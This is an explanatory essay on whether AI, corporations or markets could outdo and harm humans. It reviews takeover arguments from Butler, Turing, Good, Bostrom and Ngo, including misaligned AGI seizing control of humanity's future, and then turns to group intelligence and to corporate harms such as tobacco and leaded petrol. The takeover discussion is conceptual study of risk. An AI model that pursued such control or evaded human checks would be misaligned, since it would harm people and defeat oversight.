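# Could non-human entities surpass humans and harm them? The argument and the doubts

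## The argument and what its terms mean

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a non-human entity could become more capable than people and then harm them, in the worst case by driving them to extinction. Most recent writing on this concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but the idea is older than computers, and people have also applied it to states, armies and corporations. Those who find the argument implausible give very different reasons. Some doubt that anything could be much more intelligent than a person. Others accept that companies are already more capable than any of their customers, but say that the law mostly restrains these companies.

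In this argument, a non-human entity is anything that processes information and affects the world, other than an individual human. Organisations, markets and machines all count. The argument has four steps.

1. Some non-human entity becomes more capable than humans.
2. Its aims, or the effects of what it does, conflict with human interests.
3. Its capability gives it power.
4. Human checks fail to correct it.

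Step 2 covers effects as well as aims because a market has no aims, but a thriving coal trade can still pollute the air of people who never bought or sold coal. An agent, by contrast, is a system that chooses actions because they bring about some outcome. AI researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues or produces outcomes that conflict with what the people affected want, so an entity can be misaligned without being an agent.

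Each common doubt amounts to denying one step. Someone who thinks humans are already close to the limit of useful intelligence denies step 1. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which lists counterarguments to each argument, includes objections to the other three. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing its ability to shape its future.) The objection to step 2 is that AI systems might not usually end up with goals that harm people. The objection to step 3 is that power comes in many forms, and an advantage in competence may not outweigh the others. The objection to step 4 is that people already avoid being overpowered by companies, and might manage AI systems the same way, by tracking which ones deserve trust and making them compete for users.

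Someone can reject one step of the argument and accept the rest. For example, a lawyer might believe that oil companies are more capable than any citizen, have interests that conflict with the public's, and have the power to do great damage, but that courts and regulators hold them in check. This lawyer rejects only step 4. Evidence about how clever machines can get won't change the lawyer's mind, and it shouldn't, because the disagreement is about whether courts and regulators can prevent the harm.

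AI Impacts also notes that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which have not destroyed humanity, so anyone who makes the argument about AI alone needs to explain how AI differs from corporations.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) also divides the case about machines into four premises, but does so differently. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can.) Ngo's premises are that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will be misaligned with ours; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future as a result. Ngo gives agency its own premise but treats human checks as a condition on the whole argument, claiming only a significant chance of all this "without a concerted effort to prevent it". Ngo was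 most confident of the first premise and least confident of the second, assuming for each that the earlier ones hold.

### Capability and power

Capability is how well an entity performs tasks with the resources it has. Power is how far it can change the world against opposition, which depends on resources, rights and allies as well as capability. An entity can have much of one and little of the other. For example, a chess program that beats every living player has no power over them, and a child king may command an army with little capability of his own. Step 3 is the claim that a large enough lead in capability tends to turn into power, and it needs a separate argument.

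The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), offered one in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a slave owner, who wants the slave to be intelligent enough to help but also completely obedient. Wiener thought nobody could have both. He argued that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved to less intelligent Romans must in practice have directed their masters' actions. That seems right, but it supports only part of step 3, because the Roman could still sell a philosopher who may have decided how the household ran.

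### More capable than which humans?

"More capable than humans" can mean at least four things, depending on whether the comparison is with one ordinary person, the best expert, people with tools, or a whole society. The table uses aircraft design to show how much this choice matters. It compares a large aircraft manufacturer, and an imaginary program that produces better wing shapes than any unaided engineer could draw, with each of the four.

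| Human baseline | Manufacturer, designing an airliner | Program, designing a wing |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary person | Far ahead | Far ahead |
| The best expert, alone | Far ahead: nobody masters engines, structures and electronics well enough to do the whole job | Ahead |
| People with tools | Ahead of a small team with good software | Roughly level: engineers can run the same program and correct its mistakes |
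| A whole society | Behind: the society includes rival manufacturers, and the universities and suppliers that the firm relies on | Behind |

So one person can say that aircraft makers have surpassed humans, another can say that nothing has, and both can be right. Some of the manufacturer's lead also comes from its resources. It employs thousands of engineers, and a comparison per engineer might give quite a different result.

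The third baseline moves, because once people can use a program, it becomes one of their tools. People who use it sensibly should do at least as well as the program alone, so a machine gets clearly ahead of people with tools only when the people have nothing useful to add or make things worse by interfering. For the fourth baseline, a society contains its own companies and machines, so the fair comparison is between the entity and everybody and everything else.

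The relevant baseline depends on the harm. A company that cheats a customer needs to outmatch only that customer, but an entity that took control of humanity's future against resistance would have to outmatch a whole society, with its tools and institutions, in the abilities that decided the outcome. Evidence that a machine beats the best human expert at some task therefore supports step 1 on one reading, but falls well short of what the most alarming version of the argument requires.

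### Superintelligence and its three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition requires breadth as much as high performance. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't meet it because it is good at building aircraft and not much else, and a chess program, which is narrower still, falls even further short.

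Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent in kind. It can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, as humans can do things that other animals can't.

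*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to this chapter of the book, illustrates the differences with a baker, who might improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The forms suit different work. Collective intelligence is best at jobs that split into parts, but speed helps more with finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would need a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one.

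Companies and governments look like weaker versions of collective superintelligence, but they can be slow to think as a whole. The same guide gives the example of someone stealing a packet of chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retailer. An employee can react at once, about as fast as any individual guarding their own gum, but the organisation as a whole does no new thinking in that moment. Whatever intelligence Target applied to shoplifting went into its procedures and incentives beforehand, perhaps over months or years. No present company is a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because his definition requires performance far above that of any existing system.

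Bostrom also argued that the three forms have the same "indirect reach", meaning that each could eventually produce the others and so do whatever they can do. If he is right, the form an entity starts with affects how quickly it could gain abilities more than which abilities it could eventually have.

### Early versions of the argument

The comparison between institutions and machines goes back at least to 1651, when Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* by suggesting that automata, machines that move themselves by springs and wheels as a watch does, have a kind of artificial life. He then described the state as an "artificial man", bigger and stronger than a natural one, with sovereignty as its soul, magistrates as its joints, and laws as its reason and will. Hobbes saw no conflict of interest between the state and its people, since they had made it for their own protection.

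The English writer Samuel Butler introduced the idea of conflict, or at least of loss of control, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. Butler asked what creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it. Machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, and over the ages humans would find themselves "the inferior race". Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. This is an early doubt about step 2, though Butler noticed that it weakens if machines can one day reproduce without help. Butler ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

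Butler may not have meant all of this. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, and in a letter to Charles Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he said that he meant the chapter on machines only to show how a little ingenuity and distortion could defend an absurd proposition.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. They would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Citing *Erewhon*, he concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Scholars disagree about how far he was joking. Read literally, the passage moves from step 1 to control with almost no discussion of why the machines would want it or how people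 might prevent it. In another lecture that year, Turing did consider switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Wiener supplied much of what Turing had left out, though he began cautiously. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a governing machine that would make the state the best-informed player in every human game. Dubarle wrote that Hobbes's Leviathan was a pleasant joke by comparison. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of anybody, and that the danger was that some people would use it to control the rest. He extended the warning to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called "machines of flesh and blood". He warned that people who hand their decisions to either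 these or metal machines risk asking the wrong question and getting an answer to it.

By 1960 Wiener was taking Butler's prediction more seriously. After ten to twenty hours of learning and play, machines could now beat the people who had programmed them at checkers (draughts). Wiener argued that a machine can outdo people at a task through speed and precision without being more intelligent than they are, and that its speed also weakens their control, because they may not understand what it is doing until it has finished. His example was a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This gives steps 2 and 4 a mechanism, in which someone gives a machine a purpose that is nearly the right one and the correction comes too late.

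The statistician I. J. Good drew the most hopeful and the most drastic conclusions of the group. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that machines able to design better machines would lead either to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Good (1965) began his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Technological Singularity* later reproduced this passage.

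Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000, which did not happen. The definition also has a gap, because it compares the machine with the cleverest individual. Good inferred from this comparison that the machine could design better machines than people can, starting what Good called an "intelligence explosion". But whole companies and research fields design computers, so a machine could be better than every individual designer and still trail the industry.

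### The second species argument

Butler's comparison with horses and dogs reappears in what Ngo named the "second species" argument. AI Impacts gives it in four steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities; so if another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way; AI will in effect be such a species; so AI will dominate humans. AI Impacts lists Bostrom, Ngo, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith among those who have discussed the argument favourably.

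In this short form, it is mostly an argument for step 3, by analogy with a single case. It has no premise about what the AIs would want, and Butler's example of contented livestock shows that dominance and harm are different. Ngo adds the missing premise that the machines' goals conflict with ours. Humanity might then become only the second most powerful species on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

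Critics dispute whether intelligence is what made humans dominant, but the first premise already includes coordination as well as cognition, and coordination is a property of groups. A lone human without tools does not dominate many large animals. Human dominance has always depended on bands, armies, firms and states, which are all non-human entities in the sense defined above.

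## How organisations and markets outperform individuals

Groups of people do mental work that none of their members could do alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) lists ways this can happen. The four most important here are working in parallel, specialising, correcting one another's errors and averaging judgments. Each has its own limits, so an organisation can far outperform any individual at one task and do no better at another.

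### Parallel work

More people can do more work. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and a large accounting firm can prepare far more tax returns than a single accountant.

The gain shrinks when some of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a job would take one person 100 days, including 10 days of steps that must follow one another. A hundred people can share the other 90 days' work and finish it in less than a day, but the whole job still takes nearly 11 days, and no number of extra people can bring it below 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of the work is sequential, *n* workers speed up the job by a factor of 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*), which never exceeds 1/*s*. Real organisations usually gain less than this, because their members also spend time coordinating.

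### Specialisation

A hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors. Its staff didn't each have to discover medicine for themselves, since learning a method from someone else usually takes much less effort than working it out. Leonard Read's 1958 essay *I, Pencil* describes how making even a single pencil depends on so many trades, each slow to learn, that nobody could master them all.

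Specialisation mainly widens the range of things a group can do. A hospital's heart surgery, for example, is only as good as its heart surgeons. But people who do one thing all day also get better at it. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten people divided up the steps in making a pin, some doing two or three steps each, and together made about 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that each person working alone would have made fewer than 20 a day, so dividing the work multiplied their output at least 240 times.

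### Error correction

People are often better at spotting other people's mistakes than their own. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Marjorie Shaw, who in 1932 gave puzzles to a social psychology class, with half the students working in groups of four and half working alone. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, reanalysed the first half of the experiment, in which five groups and 21 individuals tried three puzzles. Two were about crossing a river. In one of these, three missionaries and three cannibals have a boat that holds two, only one cannibal can row, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. The third puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

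| Puzzle | Groups that solved it | Individuals who solved it | Chance that a group of four contains a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands crossing a river | 3 of 5 | 3 of 21 | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 3 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 5 | 2 of 21 | 33% |

Altogether, groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and individuals in 5 of 63. Shaw credited the groups' success to discussion among their members. On two later problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them.

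Lorge and Solomon thought groups might do better simply because they are more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle alone. If an individual has a chance *P* of solving a puzzle, a group of four contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)⁴. The last column of the table tests this explanation. Groups did slightly better than this on the husbands and the Tower of Hanoi, but with only five groups the difference could easily be luck. The explanation fails for the missionaries, which some groups solved but no individual did. Lorge and Solomon therefore suggested that a puzzle has stages, and that different members of a group can solve different stages. They roughly reproduced Shaw's results using plausible guesses about how common the ability to solve each stage was, though they chose the guesses with those results in view.

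The two accounts differ on whether a group can outperform its best member. It can if members solve different stages of a problem and combine their work, but not if the group succeeds only because one member can solve the whole problem.

A fairer test compares a group with the best of the same number of people working separately. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues did this with 760 students at the University of Illinois. The students had to solve a logic puzzle by working out which letter stood for which number in as few trials as possible (Jarrett, 2006, *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*). Scientific American reported that groups of three, four and five beat the best of the same number of individuals, but that pairs did no better than two people working separately, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. Jarrett adds that individuals may do better than groups at brainstorming.

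### Averaging and voting

In 1924 Kate Gordon asked people to judge the weights of objects. She found that group averages were more accurate than individual estimates, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones, because random errors tend to cancel out. If individual guesses are typically wrong by 10 grams and the errors are independent, the average of *n* guesses is typically wrong by 10/√*n* grams, or about 1 gram for a hundred people.

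Majority voting can similarly outperform individuals on yes-or-no questions. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. Suppose one of two answers is correct, each voter has the same probability, greater than one half, of picking it, and the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

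For example, suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of this is

Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*) ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. On average about 61 voters are right, give or take 5, so it takes very bad luck to get fewer than 51. Voters who are each right only 40% of the time get the opposite result, and their majority is right about 2% of the time.

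This is a remarkable improvement from such mediocre voters, but it depends heavily on independence. One classic model of dependence has an opinion leader whom each of the other voters copies with some probability. Suppose that the leader is also right 60% of the time, and that anyone who doesn't copy the leader votes independently as before. Every voter is then still right 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 does much worse:

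| Probability that each voter copies the leader | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% |

When half of the voters copy, the majority nearly always agrees with the leader, so 101 people are no better than one.

Secret ballots stop people copying one another's votes, but they don't make the votes independent, because jurors who hear the same lying witness will tend to make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for this. Under its assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable, but only up to a limit. That limit is the probability that the shared evidence supports the right answer plus half the probability that it supports neither answer. If the evidence is misleading in one trial out of ten and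 helpful in the rest, no jury of any size will be right more than 90% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". That seems a sensible default for elections and committees, as long as new members are about as competent as existing ones.

### Does a group have a general ability?

These results concern one task at a time, but superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires ability across many tasks. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a single general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups, in two studies with 699 people in total.

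In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18%. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50%. A group's score on the groups' main factor correlated 0.52 with its performance at checkers (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The members' average intelligence correlated only 0.18 with checkers performance, which could have been chance. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from pictures of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking.

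Other researchers were less convinced. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation in performance on many tasks. They also suspected that groups that weren't trying had inflated the correlations. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined the available results and found that the group factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on later tasks, against 0.06 for members' average intelligence. The comparison favours the group factor, though three earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between average intelligence and group performance at 0.28. Rowe and colleagues also found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed.

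In the same year, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported strong support for a general factor across 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. How well members worked together predicted a group's score better than their individual skill did. But Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't provide the missing independent confirmation. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) found that a model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning under a general factor fitted the data better.

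It is still unclear whether small groups have a general ability that differs from the intelligence of their members. Even if they do, we can learn little from Woolley and colleagues' result about how far a group can surpass a person, because they compared groups with other groups.

### Crowds against chess champions

Chess tests this more directly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played an internet game against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. The crowd evidently played far better than its typical member, though several strong young players helped it by recommending moves.

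The jury theorem assumes equally competent voters, which is one reason having more players wasn't enough. Suppose an expert finds the right move 90% of the time, and two weaker players each find it 60% of the time. If all three vote independently between two moves, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the expert would do better to ignore the others. A crowd can avoid this by following its best members, but then it plays at about their level.

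A much larger crowd did better in 2025, when a reported 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player. They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting position so that players can't rely on memorised openings. The crowd again had advisers, and Carlsen had a small edge that he couldn't exploit, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*. Carlsen said that the crowd had played soundly but perhaps had not chosen "the most enterprising options", according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Two games can't settle much, but tens of thousands of people did not outplay one exceptional person in either.

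### How prices pool knowledge

Markets combine what people know, even if those people never vote or meet. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, explained how in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Economists were then arguing about whether a central planner could run an economy as well as a market does. Hayek replied that the planner could never have the necessary knowledge, because much of it is local and temporary. A shipper, for example, may know which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts don't appear in statistics, and many would be out of date by the time they reached the planner.

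Hayek's main example was tin. If somebody finds a valuable new use for it, they buy more and the price rises, so other manufacturers use less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so their users economise as well. Soon thousands of people have adjusted to the discovery, though hardly any of them know, or need to know, what it was.

Unlike people guessing a weight, the people in Hayek's market aren't all estimating the same thing, and each may know something that nobody else does. Markets also give some people more influence than others. Someone who is confident of knowing better can buy or sell more, and people who are often wrong tend to lose the money they would need to keep influencing prices.

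Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin (2003) studied how the stock market reacted when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. The shuttle's main contractors were four large, publicly traded companies: Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Morton Thiokol and Rockwell. All four share prices fell within the hour, and so many people tried to sell Morton Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange briefly halted trading in it. By the end of the day, Thiokol was down almost 12%, while the others were down only about 2 to 3%. More than four months later, a presidential commission concluded that a faulty seal in a booster rocket made by Thiokol had caused the disaster.

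Maloney and Mulherin found that the price had moved without anyone making large trading profits, and that much of the adjustment took place during the trading halt. How traders knew is still not well understood. Some of Thiokol's engineers had argued against the launch the night before because they feared that cold weather would stiffen the seals, but their managers overruled them. So Thiokol and NASA had the relevant knowledge and failed to act on it, while the market reached the right answer within hours. But a random guess among four companies would be right a quarter of the time, and people remember this case because the market was right.

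The ordinary record of share prices is better evidence. Over long periods, most professional fund managers fail to beat a simple market index after costs, even though they have strong incentives to do so.

### When prices mislead

Prices, much like votes, go badly wrong when people's errors are correlated. If people buy shares because others are buying them, a rising price contains little new information about the company. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78% of its value by October 2002. Traders in 2000 may have made a reasonable bet on the internet that turned out badly. Mispricing in the laboratory markets of Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams (1988) is harder to explain this way. They told traders how many dividends a share would pay and the average size of each, so everybody could work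 out what the share was worth. Prices still often climbed far above this value and then crashed.

Another weakness of thin markets, which have few traders or little money at stake, is that one person can move the price. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that a single trader supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney on Intrade, a betting exchange, in the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential campaign. In a market with more money, other traders would have had more to gain from betting against a price they thought was wrong, and would have been better able to correct it.

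Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) found that even a large market full of sensible people cannot have perfectly informed prices if information costs money. If share prices already reflected everything anyone could find out about companies, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices could not come to reflect what it would reveal. In their model, traders buy information until the expected gain from having it just covers its cost. Prices therefore reflect only part of what people could know, and less of it when information is expensive. A diligent person can still know more about a particular company than its share price reflects, but on average will earn only a fair return on the work.

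### Are organisations already superintelligent?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk he gave at Harvard in November 2025, in which he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities "that humans do not have on their own". One of his examples was Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing. Nobody can teach every line worker everything about making a car, but managers found that workers became better at improving their own step when they were given carefully chosen facts about the wider process.

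Weyl is right that these institutions can do what no individual can, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires much more than that. Weyl also cares less about whether a system completes tasks as a human would than about whether it monitors itself and responds to new information. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "superintelligence" means.

There is also a factual disagreement about how broad an organisation's advantage is. An article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, argues that corporations are strongly superhuman only at work that divides into many parts. For example, Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go (a board game) in 2010 would probably have played little better than its strongest player. The article suggests that business strategy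 is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often worse strategists than their smartest employee. It points out that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, in which case outside investors seem to have judged the decision better than the managers did, despite having less information.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion and adds a model of why the quality of ideas doesn't add up across people. In his model, the quality of one person's idea averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. Each person in a team suggests an idea, and the team uses the best one. Miles's simulation gave averages of about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand. The correct figures for that spread are about 150 and 165, but his point still holds, because going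 from a hundred people to a thousand adds only 15 points, and even the best idea from the whole world's population would average only about 230.

The model also overstates how well the team would do, as Miles says, because it assumes that people's ideas are independent and that the team can recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, but a committee of human experts would probably have rejected it.

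Organisations also can't react faster than the people in them. Miles distinguishes how much work a system completes in a given time from how quickly it can finish any one task, and a large company does very well only on the first measure. AISafety.info, an introductory website, similarly says that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute. It also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity where Einstein succeeded.

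That last example is plausible, but nobody can test it, and Einstein did not work entirely alone. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him learn the geometry he needed, which earlier mathematicians had developed. Ideas accumulate when people can write them down and teach them, which is why an ordinary physics student can now solve problems that defeated Newton. This supports Weyl's case for cultures more than his case for companies, because the accumulation took centuries and most of it happened outside any one organisation.

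## How companies and markets come to act against people's interests

A hospital is much more capable than any of its patients, and it usually helps them. When an organisation does harm people, often nobody involved wanted to, because they were all responding sensibly to their own incentives.

### Owners and managers

The people who run a large company usually own very little of it. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that directors rarely watch over other people's money as carefully as they would their own. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a company and spends £1 million of its money on a private jet. The jet costs the executive £10,000 and the other owners £990,000, so the executive may buy it even if it does the company little good.

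Owners try to close this gap with targets and bonuses, but employees may then pursue the targets even when this works against what the owners want. Wells Fargo, an American bank, pressed its branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible. The number of products was a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. Many staff met it by opening accounts in customers' names without asking them, as many as 3.5 million by the bank's later estimate. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016. The customers hadn't wanted the accounts, and the shareholders gained little because most of the accounts earned almost nothing.

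Paying executives in shares gives them more reason to do what the owners want, but also more reason to make money for the owners at other people's expense. A company that served its owners perfectly could therefore still do a lot of damage.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) gives pollution as a harmful example and the wider benefits of scientific research as a good one. The price doesn't include externalities, so buyers and sellers have no financial reason to consider them.

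Suppose many small firms make the same product. It costs 100 per unit to make, including a normal return for the owners, and competition keeps the price at 100. One firm finds that dumping its waste in a river saves it 10 per unit, though this costs people downstream 30. Its rivals copy it, and competition pushes the price down to 90. The table shows a firm's extra profit or loss on each unit.

| | Rivals don't dump (price 100) | Rivals dump (price 90) |
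|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't dump | 0 | −10 |
| Firm dumps | +10 | 0 |

A firm earns 10 more per unit if it dumps, whatever its rivals do. If only one firm stops after the price has fallen, it loses 10 on every unit and will eventually go bankrupt. But once all the firms dump, they earn no more per unit than they did at the start. Buyers have gained 10 per unit and people downstream have lost 30, a net loss of 20.

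The buyers and the people downstream may even be the same people. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people who each buy one unit a year and share the harm equally, each person would save 10 on the price and suffer 30 from the pollution. Someone who paid 10 extra for a cleanly made unit would prevent 30 of harm, but that benefit would be spread over the whole town, and their own share would be only 0.03. So even well-informed townspeople who care only about themselves would keep buying the dirty product, although they would all be better off if everybody stopped.

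They could in theory agree to pay the firms 10 more per unit to stop dumping. *Rethinking Optimization* notes that such bargains work only when property rights are clear and bargaining costs are low, and that getting 1,000 people to sign an agreement and keep to it is expensive. A tax of more than 10 on each dirty unit would be much simpler.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that markets have no built-in ethical prohibitions, and that people steer them by boycotting companies, going on strike, and choosing employers and products that fit their values. These efforts are usually weaker than the harm would justify. In the example of the town, the person who makes the sacrifice bears the whole burden and receives a thousandth of the benefit, so boycotts depend on people caring about others.

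Tedesco and Marquez (2025), in *Rethinking Competition as a Non-Beneficial Mechanism in Economic Systems*, argue that competition itself systematically produces fragility, inequality and ecological damage. This seems too strong. If the first firm had saved 10 per unit by inventing a better machine, the same competition would have spread the machine to its rivals and passed the saving on to buyers. Competition rewards firms for cutting their costs in any way, and it does harm when they can do so by shifting them onto other people.

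### Tobacco

Competition can't explain what the American tobacco companies did, because they did much of it together. Most of the harm fell on their own customers, who were addicted and had been misled by the companies about the risks.

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading American medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the heads of the biggest tobacco companies responded in 1954 by setting up a research committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm and had persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. The committee gave some of its money to sceptics to create controversy among scientists and reassure smokers.

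The chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, one of these companies, wrote privately in 1963 that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. But the companies routinely denied this in public through the 1980s. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, quotes an industry memo that explains why. The memo called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", since the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. The companies also promoted voluntary codes on marketing. A 1989 planning document, described in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, shows that they knew these codes didn't work and used them to prevent binding rules.

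Lawsuits did the most to end the deception. Philip Morris partly conceded in 1997 that smoking is addictive. In 1998, 44 years after the research committee began, it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. *Tobacco Company Efforts* explains that this settlement, another in Minnesota and a later federal racketeering judgment also forced the companies to publish their internal documents.

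Smoking had started to decline much earlier, after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 11% did in 2023. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report. The companies' deception didn't cause all of these deaths, because many people would have smoked anyway, but even 1% of them would be 200,000 people.

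### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a much clearer case of an externality, because people who lived near busy roads breathed the lead whether or not they drove. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The dangers of lead were already well known, and public health experts questioned the company's decision to sell the new fuel, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*. General Motors and its partner, Standard Oil, dismissed the warnings.

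In October 1924 workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, developed severe lead poisoning. Most of them had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* reports at least 17 deaths among refinery workers. The following April Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that it would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

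Henderson was right. Sales stopped for about a year while a government committee investigated, then resumed when the committee found no good grounds for a ban. According to Kovarik's *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, executives falsely claimed that there was no alternative to lead. The industry paid for most of the research on what lead does to health, and could stop scientists from publishing it. The companies knew that the compound could kill their workers, but they had less evidence about what exhaust fumes were doing to everybody else, partly because they controlled the research.

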